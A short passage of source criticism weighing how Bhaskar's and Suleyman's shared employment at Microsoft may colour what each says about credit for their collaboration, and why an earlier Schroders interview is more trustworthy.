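Bhaskar and Suleyman now both work at Microsoft, which is a reason to be careful with anything either says about the collaboration from now on. Bhaskar has good reason to play down his own share, since Suleyman is his boss and part of his job is explaining Microsoft AI to the public. Suleyman might give Bhaskar generous credit, or he might prefer readers to think of the ideas as his own, especially now that one of them is company policy. The Schroders interview is more useful because it took place before Suleyman went to Microsoft, when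 the main thing either man had to gain was book sales. A later statement would carry more weight if it went against the speaker's interest, for instance if Suleyman said that Bhaskar had written the history that Gates admired.
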